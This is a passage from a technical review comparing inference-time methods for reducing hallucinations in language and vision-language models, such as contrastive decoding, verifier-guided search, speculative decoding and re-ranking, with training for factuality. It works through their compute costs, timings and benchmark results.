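| AFTER | 39.6% | 10.5% | 76.5% |
| CAAC | 38.2% | 12.1% | 74.4% |
| CEI | 31.0% | 9.5% | 68.6% |

The three methods that lowered the share of faulty captions also lowered recall, and CEI, the most effective, lowered it the most. Fazli and colleagues call this risk suppression, meaning that the model makes fewer errors because its captions contain fewer claims. CLOSE showed the same trade-off more directly, losing more real objects as its verifier became stricter.

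But saying less can't explain the whole improvement. If CEI had dropped objects at random, the share of mentioned objects that were absent would have stayed near 14.8%. It fell to 9.5%, so CEI removed a larger share of the false objects than of the real ones. The trade-off with coverage was also sometimes small or absent. On the AMBER benchmark, AFTER slightly reduced LLaVA-1.5's hallucinations while raising coverage from 48.7% to 51.4%. With LLaVA-NeXT, it cut the share of hallucinated responses from 50.3% to 35.6% and lost only 2.4 points of coverage.

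Fazli and colleagues also used 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images to test whether the methods affected other abilities. No method improved the overall score on all three models. Recognition of fine detail improved by more than one point in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and method. With LLaVA-1.5, AGLA gained 6.4 points in mathematics and lost 10.4 in science and technology. A search that rewrites only flagged text should affect unrelated answers less than a method that alters the model's calculations at every token, but frequent false alarms would narrow the difference.

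## What does the search cost, and could the same computation be better spent?

Correction during decoding adds the time for checking the text and for rebuilding whatever the verifier flags. The average time per token is roughly

time = g + c + f · r

where g is the time the base model takes to write a token, c is the time to check it, f is the share of tokens the program rebuilds, and r is the time to rebuild one. Suppose writing takes 20 milliseconds (ms), checking 5 ms and rebuilding 100 ms. If the program rebuilds 10% of the tokens, the average is 35 ms. At 30% it is 55 ms, and even with no flags at all it is 25 ms.

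### Why checking is cheaper than branching

A model uses all its weights each time it writes a token. With a single user, it spends most of its time moving the weights from the graphics card's memory to the card's processors, which then do little arithmetic with them. The model can score several tokens of existing text in one pass, reading the weights only once. In *Lossless but Not Free* (2026), a study of consumer hardware, a pass over one token took 35.2 ms and a pass over five took 42.3 ms, so the four extra tokens added only 20% to the time.

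This saving depends on the software. The same study ran a compressed 7-billion-parameter model with a different library, which read the weights again for each token in a short block. A pass took 51.0 ms for two tokens, 74.7 ms for three and 164.9 ms for five. The library used another routine between nine and thirteen tokens, and the time fell to about 141 ms.

Branching is slower because the model has to generate new text one token at a time. Branches at the same level can share a forward pass, but each level needs its own, and a rollout needs one for every token up to the end of the answer. KCTS runs 50 simulations before it writes each token, or 1,600 for a 32-token reply.

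Besides letting the search roll back with little compute, the KV cache lets branches share everything before they split, if the software supports this. In Llama-2-7B, the cache takes about half a megabyte per token. Eight separate caches of a 1,000-token text would take about 4 gigabytes (GB), while eight three-token branches from a shared text would add about 12 megabytes. The weights of a reference model take far more memory. At the usual 16 bits per weight, a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB and a 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 GB.

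### What Monitoring Decoding's timings show

The timing test in *Monitoring Decoding* used Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA, with one A100 graphics card and one question at a time.

| Method | Time per token (ms) | Relative to greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 19.9 | 1.0 |
| Monitoring Decoding | 113.8 | 5.7 |
| Self-Refine | 182.6 | 9.2 |
| Integrative Decoding | 183.1 | 9.2 |
| Universal self-consistency | 245.8 | 12.3 |
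| Fine-grained self-consistency | 316.7 | 15.9 |

Monitoring Decoding is the fastest of the five correction methods compared here, but the comparison favours it because Chang and colleagues timed the sampling methods with eight answers per question and measured their accuracy with four. If time is proportional to the number of answers, the last three methods in the table would take about 92, 123 and 158 ms with four. The first would then be faster than Monitoring Decoding and the second nearly as fast.

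The paper's two speed measures for Monitoring Decoding are also inconsistent. The reported latency is 113.8 ms per token, or 8.8 tokens per second, but the reported throughput is 19.0 tokens per second, or 53 ms per token. The two measures match for every other method. Depending on which figure is right, Monitoring Decoding takes either 5.7 or 2.6 times as long as greedy decoding. The hardware is also unclear, since the 70-billion-parameter reference model does not fit on an 80 GB card at 16 bits. Compressing the model or keeping part of it off the card would change the timing.

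The published numbers allow a rough estimate of where the time goes. Let L be the time for one pass of the reference model, and assume that L is the same for one token as for three. Each block of three tokens needs one pass for the check, so checking takes L/3 per token. If the tree needs one pass of each model per level, rebuilding takes 19.9 + L per token. The program rebuilt 27% of the tokens in this setting, so

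113.8 = 19.9 + L/3 + 0.27 × (19.9 + L)

which gives an L of about 147 ms. On these assumptions, checking takes 49 ms per token and repairs take 45 ms. A perfect answer that never triggered a repair would still take 69 ms per token, 3.5 times as long as greedy decoding. Reducing false alarms can therefore remove less than half of the added time.

### What Token-Guard's timings show

Zhu and colleagues timed whole answers from Llama-3.1-8B on one A40 GPU. The figures are averages over four of their question sets, and the token counts include text the program later discarded.

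| Method | Seconds per answer | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 9.7 | 777 |
| Tree-of-Thought | 54.3 | 3,537 |
| Predictive Decoding | 95.5 | 8,226 |
| Token-Guard | 113.3 | 12,113 |
| Guided decoding | 119.4 | 15,295 |

On average, Token-Guard took almost 12 times as long as chain-of-thought prompting, although it uses no second model. Its time ranged from 32 seconds on questions about medical abstracts to 301 seconds on questions about COVID-19, and few people would wait that long for a short answer from a passage they had supplied.

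Guided decoding took slightly longer than Token-Guard, yet its average F1 was about the same as chain-of-thought's, so more computation alone doesn't explain Token-Guard's higher score. However, chain-of-thought could produce nearly 12 answers in the time Token-Guard takes to produce one, and Zhu and colleagues did not test generating that many and choosing among them.

The Token-Guard paper reports that its method used at most 21.6% of the GPU's memory, compared with 21.3% for chain-of-thought. The paper's memory percentages can't all include the model's weights. Predictive Decoding peaked at 4.1%, or 1.6 GB of the listed 40 GB, but an 8-billion-parameter model takes 4 GB even when compressed to 4 bits per weight. The figures still suggest that Token-Guard's bookkeeping needs little memory.

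### Changing the probabilities instead of searching

Contrastive decoding keeps a single continuation and changes the scores of the next token. A model computes a raw score z for each token before turning the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues define the contrastive score in their survey as

z + α(z − z′)

where z′ comes from a weaker source and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose Sydney has a z of 2.0 and Canberra 1.8, while the weaker source gives them 1.9 and 0.8. With α = 1 the new scores are 2.1 and 2.8, so Canberra wins. The method assumes that whatever the stronger source adds is more likely to be true.

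The extra computation depends on the weaker source. DoLa takes z′ from an earlier layer of the same model, which the model computes anyway. VCD, for vision-language models, runs the model a second time with a noisy copy of the image. CODE has the model describe the image first and uses that description for the contrast. In *Rethinking Visual Neglect*, Wu, Zhang and Song (2026) timed these methods and OPERA with LLaVA-1.5 on one RTX 3090 card. OPERA is a search that keeps several partial captions and goes back to choose other tokens when it detects a pattern of attention associated with hallucination. The last column covers 500 photographs.

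| Method | Time per token (ms) | Captions with an absent object |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.7 | 57.6% |
| DoLa | 33.7 | 74.4% |
| VCD | 56.0 | 57.6% |
| CODE | 113.1 | 51.8% |
| OPERA | 464.0 | 70.4% |
| CAS | 28.1 | 35.8% |

OPERA was almost 16 times as slow as greedy decoding. Its running time had a standard deviation of 385 ms, so a user could not predict how long a caption would take. It also repeated itself about 39 times as often as greedy decoding, which suggests that its recommended settings did not suit this test. CAS, the researchers' own method, had the best result and took no measurable extra time. After a short preparation with about a hundred examples, it adds fixed vectors to the hidden states in four layers. So a slower method is not necessarily more accurate, at least for objects in photographs.

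DoLa's results on text are also uneven. In Chang and colleagues' tests, it changed accuracy on TriviaQA by −0.3 points for Llama-2-7B, +1.2 for Llama-3-8B and −7.7 for Gemma-2-2B. On GSM8K, all three models lost between 7 and 13 points. The researchers used DoLa's setting for higher layers throughout, which may suit short answers better than long calculations. DoLa takes little enough compute to try, but these results give little reason to assume it will help on a given task without testing it there.

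### Intervening only when the risk is high

If most tokens are fine, a program could save computation by leaving them alone. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *HALMES* with five contrastive methods for vision-language models. A small classifier computes a risk score from how the model has divided its attention between the image, the prompt and the earlier text over the last several tokens. The program switches contrastive decoding on when the score stays above one threshold, and off when it stays below a lower one. The gap between the thresholds keeps the program from switching back and forth on small changes.

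The classifier separated risky passages from normal ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.91 for both Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. But contrastive decoding was active at about 70% of steps, far more than the share of words that name absent objects. Hu and colleagues measured the classifier just before nouns, where it wrongly flagged 13% to 20% of normal passages as risky. It may flag passages more often elsewhere.

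Using contrastive decoding selectively was slightly slower than using it at every step. Skipping the second pass at 30% of steps should have saved time, so the program probably still runs that pass or has to update the second KV cache afterwards. In the cost account, the classifier adds to c without making f · r much smaller.

The benefit was higher accuracy. The next table shows averages over the five contrastive methods on 100 photographs, and includes a control that applied the correction at a random 70% of steps.

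| When contrastive decoding is on | Share of mentioned objects that are absent | Captions with an absent object | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 13.1% | 36.4% | 40.7% |
| Random 70% of steps | 14.6% | 36.9% | 40.8% |
| HALMES | 12.3% | 32.4% | 44.8% |

In the random control, using the correction less often did not help by itself, so the choice of steps mattered. In a separate test of the thresholds, allowing more false alarms raised the share of faulty answers from 31% to 49%. On the AMBER benchmark, however, HALMES made two of the five methods worse with Qwen3-VL-8B.

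To save time, a trigger must take little compute and let the program skip the compute-heavy step entirely. Monitoring Decoding's trigger takes a lot of compute because it is the 70-billion-parameter model. A probe on the base model's hidden states could determine when to run that model, though it would miss some errors.

### Writing several complete answers

Best-of-N uses a verifier to choose among N complete answers, while self-consistency takes a vote on the final answer and so needs no verifier. Wang, Wang and Nie (2025) explain in *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* that a hard problem often has several valid solutions, and that agreement between independent attempts makes an answer more credible. Voting requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers. For free text, universal self-consistency has the model read all its answers and choose the most consistent one.

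In Chang and colleagues' tests, universal self-consistency with four answers raised accuracy on TriviaQA by 0.5 to 2.0 points over greedy decoding. On GSM8K it lowered the accuracy of all three models, by 11.3 points for Gemma-2-2B. The likely cause is the last step, where a small model has to judge its own answers. GSM8K answers are numbers, so a program could have counted them and picked the most common one, but the tests did not include this ordinary majority vote.

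It also doesn't test best-of-N with the larger model as the verifier, which would be a natural baseline for the tree search. The base model would write eight answers in parallel, and the reference model would score them all in one pass. This would be fast because the smaller model does all the writing and the larger one only reads finished text.

For a 50-token answer, Monitoring Decoding takes 50 × 113.8 ms, or 5.7 seconds. Re-ranking would be faster. The base model, at its usual speed, would write eight answers in parallel in about 1 second, and the reference model would then score their 400 tokens. Even if scoring took five times as long as the estimated 147 ms, the total would be about 1.7 seconds. Chen and colleagues' results with database queries suggest that re-ranking would be at least as accurate, since it beat tree search with every real verifier they tested.

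Choosing the best of several complete answers works less well as answers get longer. Suppose each claim independently has a 90% chance of being true and the verifier is perfect. An answer with 10 claims is free of errors 35% of the time, so eight attempts include at least one flawless answer 97% of the time. With 50 claims, 0.5% of answers are flawless, and eight attempts include one 4% of the time. The best of eight long biographies will usually still contain errors, while a program that repairs single sentences can remove them one by one. The case for correction during decoding is therefore much stronger for long answers than for the short questions that Monitoring Decoding was tested on.

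### Longer reasoning and retrieval

A model can also spend extra time reasoning before it answers. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of snowballing, telling GPT-4 to think step by step removed most of its errors. The extra text takes time to generate, but the method needs no verifier or second model. It works when the model can derive the answer, as with questions about prime numbers or flight connections, but not when the answer is a fact the model never learned.

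Retrieval supplies facts the model lacks, and the model can read them quickly because it processes the tokens of a prompt in parallel, as it does when checking finished text. Reading 2,000 tokens of documents takes a 7-billion-parameter model about 28 trillion operations, which an A100 running at half its peak speed finishes in about a fifth of a second. Writing 2,000 tokens at 20 ms each takes 40 seconds. Finding the documents adds some delay, and a wrong or irrelevant document can mislead the model.

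For obscure facts, retrieval looks like a better first use of extra computation than a larger search tree. Varshney and colleagues' verifier worked far better with web search than from memory, and the retrieval method Self-RAG slightly outscored Token-Guard. Retrieval can also be combined with search, for example by having KCTS check against a retrieved page.

### Letting the larger model answer

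Monitoring Decoding already requires loading the larger model, which could write the answer itself. This would use less memory, since the 7-billion-parameter model wouldn't be needed. It would probably also be more accurate, because the search recovered only about 45% to 75% of the larger model's advantage.

Using the small model seems to save only a modest amount of time. At an estimated 147 ms per pass, the larger model alone would be about 30% slower than Monitoring Decoding, which takes 113.8 ms per token. If the paper's throughput figure is correct instead, the same calculation gives about 45 ms per pass, and the larger model would be faster than Monitoring Decoding, which would take 53 ms per token.

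More generally, under the same assumptions, Monitoring Decoding is faster than the larger model only if

g(1 + f) < L(2/3 − f)

When Monitoring Decoding rebuilds 27% of tokens, it is faster only if the larger model is more than 3.2 times as slow as the small one. At 39%, the highest share in the experiments, the larger model has to be 5 times as slow. Above two thirds, Monitoring Decoding can't be faster, however slow the larger model is.

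#### Speculative decoding

With speculative decoding, the larger model can also write faster by checking the small model's drafts. It scores several drafted tokens in one pass, and the program accepts or rejects them in order. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the first three of five drafted tokens pass and the fourth fails. The program keeps the first three, replaces the fourth and drops the fifth, so one pass of the larger model produces four tokens before the next draft starts.

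The test uses the same ratio as Monitoring Decoding. With p for the small model's probability and q for the larger model's, the rule in *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) is to accept a drafted token x with probability

min(1, q(x) / p(x))

After rejecting a token, the program draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, q(x) − p(x)), the amount by which the larger model's probability for a token exceeds the small model's. If the program accepts every drafted token, it can draw one more from the scores the larger model has already computed.

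This reproduces the larger model's distribution exactly. The probability that the small model drafts x and the program accepts it is p(x) · min(1, q(x)/p(x)) = min(p(x), q(x)). Replacements add max(0, q(x) − p(x)), which brings the total to q(x), the larger model's probability of x.

Suppose the small model gives Sydney a probability of 0.60, Canberra 0.30 and Melbourne 0.10, while the larger model gives them 0.03, 0.90 and 0.07. The program accepts 5% of the small model's Sydney drafts, so Sydney appears 3% of the time. It accepts every Canberra draft, which adds 30%, and 70% of the Melbourne drafts, which adds 7%. It rejects the remaining 60% of all drafts and replaces each with Canberra, the only city that the larger model rates higher than the small model does. This raises Canberra's share to 90%.

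Monitoring Decoding's output doesn't follow either model's distribution and can't include a token that the small model ranks too low. Speculative decoding has neither limitation.

The speed of speculative decoding depends on how often the models agree. *Not-a-Bandit* (2025) gives the acceptance rate for one token as Σ min(p(x), q(x)), which is 40% in the example and 100% for identical models. If each of K drafted tokens passes with probability a, one round yields on average

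1 + a + a² + … + a^K

tokens. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, measured an acceptance rate of 75% when a 1-billion-parameter model drafted mathematics answers for Llama-3-70B. At that rate, drafting three tokens at a time yields about 2.7 tokens per round.

With the models used in Monitoring Decoding, each round of speculative decoding would take three steps of the small model and one pass of the larger one, or about 207 ms. That is 76 ms per token, compared with 113.8 ms for Monitoring Decoding. Monitoring Decoding would be faster only if the acceptance rate fell below about 48%. If we use the paper's throughput figure instead, speculative decoding is still faster, at about 38 ms per token compared with 53 ms.

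These estimates rely on incomplete timings and on an acceptance rate measured with other models on another task. But they suggest that someone with both models in memory could get the larger model's answers in less time than the search takes, which is a serious objection to Monitoring Decoding as tested.

The objection does not apply to every search. Speculative decoding also reproduces the larger model's false statements. A verifier that checks claims against documents, or a probe trained on labelled errors, can correct errors that the larger model would make. Either could also guide a search over the larger model's text. Monitoring Decoding might still make sense if a user needs the small model's style or training, or if each model gets some facts right that the other gets wrong and the combination is more accurate than either. Chang and colleagues did not test either case.

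In practice, speculative decoding does not always reproduce the model's usual output exactly. Liu and colleagues found slight differences even when the model always takes its most likely token. They also found them without speculative decoding when they changed the number of requests per batch, because batch size can affect how computers round numbers.

### On a busy server

A server processes many users' requests in the same pass, so it reads the weights only once for all of them. This uses up the spare arithmetic capacity that lets checking add little time when there is a single user. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a tutorial, places this point at about 64 requests per batch.

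The best measurements of this effect come from speculative decoding. Liu and colleagues tested it on H100 cards in vLLM, a widely used serving program. With EAGLE, which drafts tokens with a small added network, Llama-3.1-8B ran 1.73 times as fast as normal on mathematics problems when the batch held one request, but only 1.21 times as fast when it held 128. Drafting a small tree of alternatives instead of a single sequence helped slightly with one request, but this advantage disappeared as the batch grew. Trees send more tokens to the larger model, and most of them go unused.

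*Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) reports that larger batches increased the speed-up from speculative decoding for Llama-3.1-8B but reduced it for Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters. With long texts, reading the KV cache can take so long that even a busy server has spare arithmetic capacity.

Verifiers can use batches too. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) describes a system that queues finished steps and checks many of them together. Batching uses the hardware more efficiently, but some branches have to wait for the queue to fill, so the system limits the delay. A method like Monitoring Decoding would face this wait every three tokens, because the base model can't continue until the block passes the reference model's check.

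Monitoring Decoding reports timings only for one question at a time. On a busy server, its extra passes would compete with other users' requests, so the slowdown could exceed 5.7 times. Best-of-N could also slow down more, because its eight parallel answers add little time only while the hardware has spare capacity.

### Comparing methods at equal cost

A fair comparison would give every method the same models and documents. For Monitoring Decoding, the baselines should include the larger model alone, the larger model with the small one drafting, and the larger model re-ranking eight answers from the small one. A method that checks against Wikipedia should be compared with a model that has the same pages in its prompt.

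Researchers should also measure accuracy and time in the same runs. Time per answer is a better measure than time per token, because the methods produce answers of different lengths. Researchers should report the times of the slowest answers separately, since OPERA's times vary widely and Token-Guard's average five minutes on one question set. They should also test each method under light and heavy server load and at several time limits, because the most accurate method at two seconds may not be the most accurate at ten.

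The test questions should include some that need long answers, as well as trivia. Short questions favour re-ranking, because one of eight attempts is often entirely right. Repairing single sentences has an advantage in a biography with 50 claims, and comparing the two methods with equal computation could show whether that advantage is large enough to justify the checks.

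## How does search compare with training a model to be more factual?

A developer can also train the base model to make fewer false statements, which uses computation once, before anyone asks a question, instead of on every answer. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) calls changes to a model's data or training "prevention" and repairs to its output "mitigation". Ordinary training teaches a model to guess, so prevention has to counteract that.

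### Why training leaves models guessing

In pretraining, a model learns to predict a large collection of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* relates a model's rate of false statements to an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Half of the statements to judge come from the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and half are random falsehoods. The language model can act as the judge by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible falsehoods. Then

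writing error ≥ 2 × judging error − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, and δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives the accepted statements and their share of the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict the text better just by rescaling its probabilities.

To prove the bound, let x be the share of falsehoods that the judge accepts and y the share of valid text that it rejects, so the judging error is (x + y)/2. Each accepted falsehood has a probability above 1/E, so their total probability is at least x. The rejected statements have a total probability of at least y − δ. Valid statements make up at most V/E of that, since each has a probability of 1/E or less, and falsehoods make up the rest. Adding the probabilities of the accepted and rejected falsehoods gives the bound.

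A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong replies and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E, the ratio of valid to wrong replies, is about 0.005. If the judging error is 10% and δ is 0.02, at least 17% of the replies will be wrong.

Birthdays are hard to judge because they follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, then according to the paper, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts seen once is a standard estimate of how often an unseen fact will come up. A model could avoid these errors by answering a fixed list of questions and otherwise saying "I don't know", but such a model would be bad at predicting text.

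Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, and it does reduce some errors, such as common misconceptions. But developers also want high benchmark scores, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper give no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 20% chance on each of 40 others. If it always answers, it gets about 65 right and 35 wrong. If it declines the 40 hard questions, it gets about 57 right and 3 wrong. Always answering earns a higher score despite producing almost 12 times as many errors. Researchers also reward guessing when they grade search methods only on the share of correct answers, as on TriviaQA.

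### Ranking answers by accuracy

Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers so that it favours the better one. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, created such pairs without human labels. They had Llama-1-7B write ten short biographies of each of 296 people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. They used GPT-3.5 to split these texts into claims and scored the claims in two ways. In the first, a small model checked each claim against Wikipedia. In the second, GPT-3.5 turned the claim into a question, and Llama-1-7B answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of those answers that fell in the largest matching group. In each pair, the text with the higher average score counted as better. Ten biographies of one person make 45 pairs, so the method produced up to 13,320 pairs of biographies.

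They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

−log σ(β · [log p(y_w)/p₀(y_w) − log p(y_l)/p₀(y_l)])

where y_w is the better answer, y_l the worse one, p the probability under the model in training, and p₀ the probability under the original model. The loss falls as the better answer becomes more likely, relative to the original model, than the worse one. A lower β lets the model move further from where it started.

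The better answer in a pair may still contain false sentences, and DPO makes those more likely too. *Mask-DPO* (2025) describes a remedy that labels every sentence as correct or incorrect. The model learns only from the correct sentences in the better answer and the incorrect ones in the worse answer. If the better biography has the right birthplace and the wrong university, training reinforces only the birthplace.

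A different problem with ordinary preference data is that people sometimes prefer the less accurate answer. F-DPO, the method in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026), corrects for this using a true-or-false label on each answer. It lowered Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate from 42.4% to 8.4%, though the model also became slightly less helpful. Standard DPO often raised the hallucination rate.

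### Rewarding true claims

In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training and receives a reward for each, so the reward can penalize errors that appear only as the model changes. A fixed set of pairs can't do this. But a reward for the wrong thing can make a model less factual. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models can hallucinate more than other models despite being more accurate on tasks, and that reinforcement learning can carry a "hallucination tax". *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on six sets of long-form questions. It suggests that reasoning models can hallucinate more because developers mostly reward correct mathematics and code, which a program can check, and often overlook factual accuracy.

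*Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports that rewarding accuracy alone can also fail. For example, a model could earn a perfect score by writing one safe sentence. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore starts from an ideal reward that includes both precision, the share of claims that are true, and recall, the share of relevant facts that the answer includes. Suppose a question has 20 relevant facts. An answer with five claims, all true and relevant, has 100% precision and 25% recall. An answer with 20 claims, 15 true and relevant, has 75% precision and 75% recall. The second answer earns a higher reward if the two measures count equally.

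In practice, nobody has a complete list of relevant facts. The method uses a checklist of verified facts the base model can already state, so it doesn't push the model to claim things it never learned. *From Refuse to Richness* describes a related reward based on a list of information each answer should cover.

Checking claims during training also takes time. VeriScore, an automatic evaluation that searches the web for evidence, can take several minutes per answer. At three minutes each, checking 50,000 training answers one after another would take 2,500 hours. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* avoids these searches with a reward model trained in advance to judge truthfulness. Like the verifier in a tree search, this model scores text, but its scores are used to update the base model's weights instead of to choose among branches.

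### Rewarding "I don't know"

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes a scoring rule under which guessing no longer pays. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper lists it as 2, which doesn't match its formula). The model that always answered would then score 65 − 105 = −40, and the one that declined the hard questions would score 57 − 9 = 48.

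Stating the threshold lets the same model serve both users who want its best guess and users who want only answers it is sure of. The paper proposes the rule for benchmarks and doesn't train a model with it, but a developer could use the same score as a training reward.

The rule is only as reliable as the model's confidence. If a model is 95% sure that Sydney is Australia's capital, it should expect to score better by answering at every threshold below 0.95. Tan and colleagues found many errors of this kind, which a model repeated every time they sampled it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but that reinforcement learning can weaken this match. That would also make a verifier based on token probabilities less reliable.

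### Labelling single tokens

The most detailed training signal is a label on every token. Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, trained models on summaries in which another model had inserted errors. They labeled each token as faithful or corrupted. For example, "October" was corrupted where it had replaced "November". Their method, TOPL, adds LoRA adapters and a small classifier to the base model and trains both to predict these labels. After training, they discard the classifier and merge the adapters into the model, which then generates text as usual.

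It isn't obvious why learning to judge tokens would change what a model writes. The explanation lies in how an adapter changes a hidden state h:

h′ = Wh + α · Σ_i v_i (c_i · h)

Here W is the original layer and α is a constant. The product c_i · h measures how strongly the hidden state h points in the direction of c_i, and the adapter adds the vector v_i in proportion to that measurement. If c_i responds to unfaithful tokens, v_i can push the model away from them.

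Huang and colleagues found some support for this account in Qwen3-8B. The detecting directions separated faithful from corrupted tokens with an average AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.63 after ordinary fine-tuning on good summaries. Pushing hidden states further along the learned vectors made summaries more faithful up to a point, and pushing them the other way made summaries less faithful. TOPL therefore builds something like a verifier and its correction into the model, and they add no extra time once merged.

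The researchers tested the trained models on 11 sets of documents not used in training. A separate 7-billion-parameter model scored how well each document supported the sentences in its summary. The table gives the average scores, from 0 to 100. Unlikelihood training directly lowers the probability of tokens marked as bad. The last row uses TOPL's approach with one label per summary.

| Training method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
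|---|---|---|---|
| TOPL | 87.3 | 86.2 | 84.0 |
| Fine-tuning on good summaries | 85.1 | 85.6 | 82.2 |
| DPO | 84.7 | 85.6 | 81.2 |
| Unlikelihood training | 83.7 | 86.6 | 83.0 |
| One label per summary | 84.3 | 81.4 | 81.6 |

Labelling tokens instead of whole summaries added 2.4 to 4.8 points. TOPL beat ordinary fine-tuning by less, 0.6 to 2.2 points. But on new documents from the training collection, Gemma scored 81.2 with TOPL, below its scores with fine-tuning (83.7) and DPO (84.8). Training on random labels improved Qwen3-8B over its untrained version, so not all of that model's gain came from learning what was false. With Llama and Gemma, training on random labels produced substantially worse summaries than training on real ones. These tests measure faithfulness to a document, so they don't show whether TOPL would help a model recall a fact such as someone's birthplace.

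### Training against decoding methods

The fairest comparison applies both approaches to the same base model. Tian and colleagues compared their preference tuning with DoLa, which contrasts a model's layers, and with inference-time intervention (ITI), which shifts hidden states in a direction associated with true claims. They tested the methods on 59 people and 50 medical conditions left out of training. The table gives the average number of true and false claims per biography, and the percentage of claims that were true on each task.

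| Model and method | True claims | False claims | Biographies, % true | Medical, % true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1-7B, fine-tuned | 13.8 | 12.2 | 56.8 | 63.0 |
| + ITI | 11.7 | 6.7 | 66.9 | 63.3 |
| + DoLa | 11.8 | 3.8 | 75.4 | 57.6 |
| + tuning on Wikipedia checks | 14.8 | 3.8 | 81.2 | 70.7 |
| + tuning on confidence | 10.6 | 2.9 | 78.3 | 64.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1 | 63.5 |
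| + ITI | 18.5 | 5.8 | 76.0 | 73.0 |
| + DoLa | 13.4 | 5.8 | 69.6 | 69.0 |
| + tuning on Wikipedia checks | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5 | 78.3 |
| + tuning on confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6 | 70.4 |

Tuning on Wikipedia checks had the highest accuracy in all four comparisons. It also increased the number of true claims in the biographies, so the gain in accuracy didn't come only from making fewer claims. Tuning on confidence made the biographies more accurate but reduced the number of true claims. Tuning on Wikipedia checks had a smaller lead over decoding methods with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had already had preference training. That model's biographies were 74.8% accurate without either method, 80.2% with DoLa and 83.1% with tuning on Wikipedia checks.

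The automatic evaluation used the same kind of Wikipedia check as the training, which could have favoured the tuned models. Tian and colleagues therefore had people check some of the Llama-1 answers. In the human check, tuning raised accuracy from 58.2% to 84.6% on biographies and from 66.2% to 83.8% on medical questions. The automatic evaluation of the same sample showed about the same gain on biographies but a gain of 27.2 points instead of 17.6 on medical questions, so it may have exaggerated the improvement there.

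DoLa and ITI keep only one continuation, so these results don't show how tuning compares with search. Researchers often compare new decoding methods only with other decoding methods. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* (2026) compares its method with ordinary decoding, DoLa, ITI and two other decoding methods. Chang and colleagues compared Monitoring Decoding only with methods that need no training. Neither paper tests a version of the base model trained for factuality, and none of the comparisons described so far tests a verifier-guided tree search against such a model.

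In separate papers, SHARS raised the factual precision of Qwen3-32B's biographies by 21 points, and tuning on Wikipedia checks raised Llama-2-7B's by 19. Both also increased the number of true claims. The models and the people they wrote about differ, so we can't tell from these numbers which approach is more accurate. But SHARS uses 10 to 50 times as much computation as greedy decoding for every answer, while the tuned model generates text at its usual speed.

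### Cost, access and side effects

Training takes more work at the start. Computing the confidence scores in Tian and colleagues' method for 2,960 training biographies, with about 26 claims each, would require roughly 1.5 million short answers. SHARS uses similar questions to check its claims, but repeats the process for every user. Human checking would be slower. Tian and colleagues cite a project in which professional fact-checkers spent about nine minutes on each biography, at about $4 apiece. At that rate, checking all 2,960 would take 444 hours and cost nearly $12,000.

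The better choice depends on how many answers the model will write. Suppose training and labelling take 100 hours on one graphics card. Token-Guard took about 104 seconds longer per answer than chain-of-thought prompting, so training would take less total time after about 3,500 answers. Monitoring Decoding would add about 4.7 seconds to a 50-token answer, which raises that number to about 77,000. A popular service would pass either number quickly, but a researcher with a few hundred questions may not reach either.

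Some decoding methods are faster than search. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) describes a small added network that turns layer contrasting on or off at each token. Decoding this way takes only 3% to 5% longer than with DoLa, which itself adds little time. With so little added time, the choice depends almost entirely on which method is more accurate.

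Training requires the model's weights or a service that will fine-tune the model. It can be done on modest hardware, since Huang and colleagues trained TOPL on a single workstation graphics card. The access required for search depends on the verifier. HaluSearch can work with sampled text, Monitoring Decoding requires token probabilities from two models, and a probe requires hidden states. A user of a closed model may therefore be able to run only some of these searches.

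Training also affects answers that were already fine. Tian and colleagues noticed that the tuned models wrote simpler sentences and sometimes listed facts out of chronological order. GPT-4 rated the tuned Llama-1 as less conversational on 31 of 40 questions. Search doesn't change the weights, so a program can turn it off for a poem or a joke. But while it is on, the verifier's false alarms can make answers vaguer.

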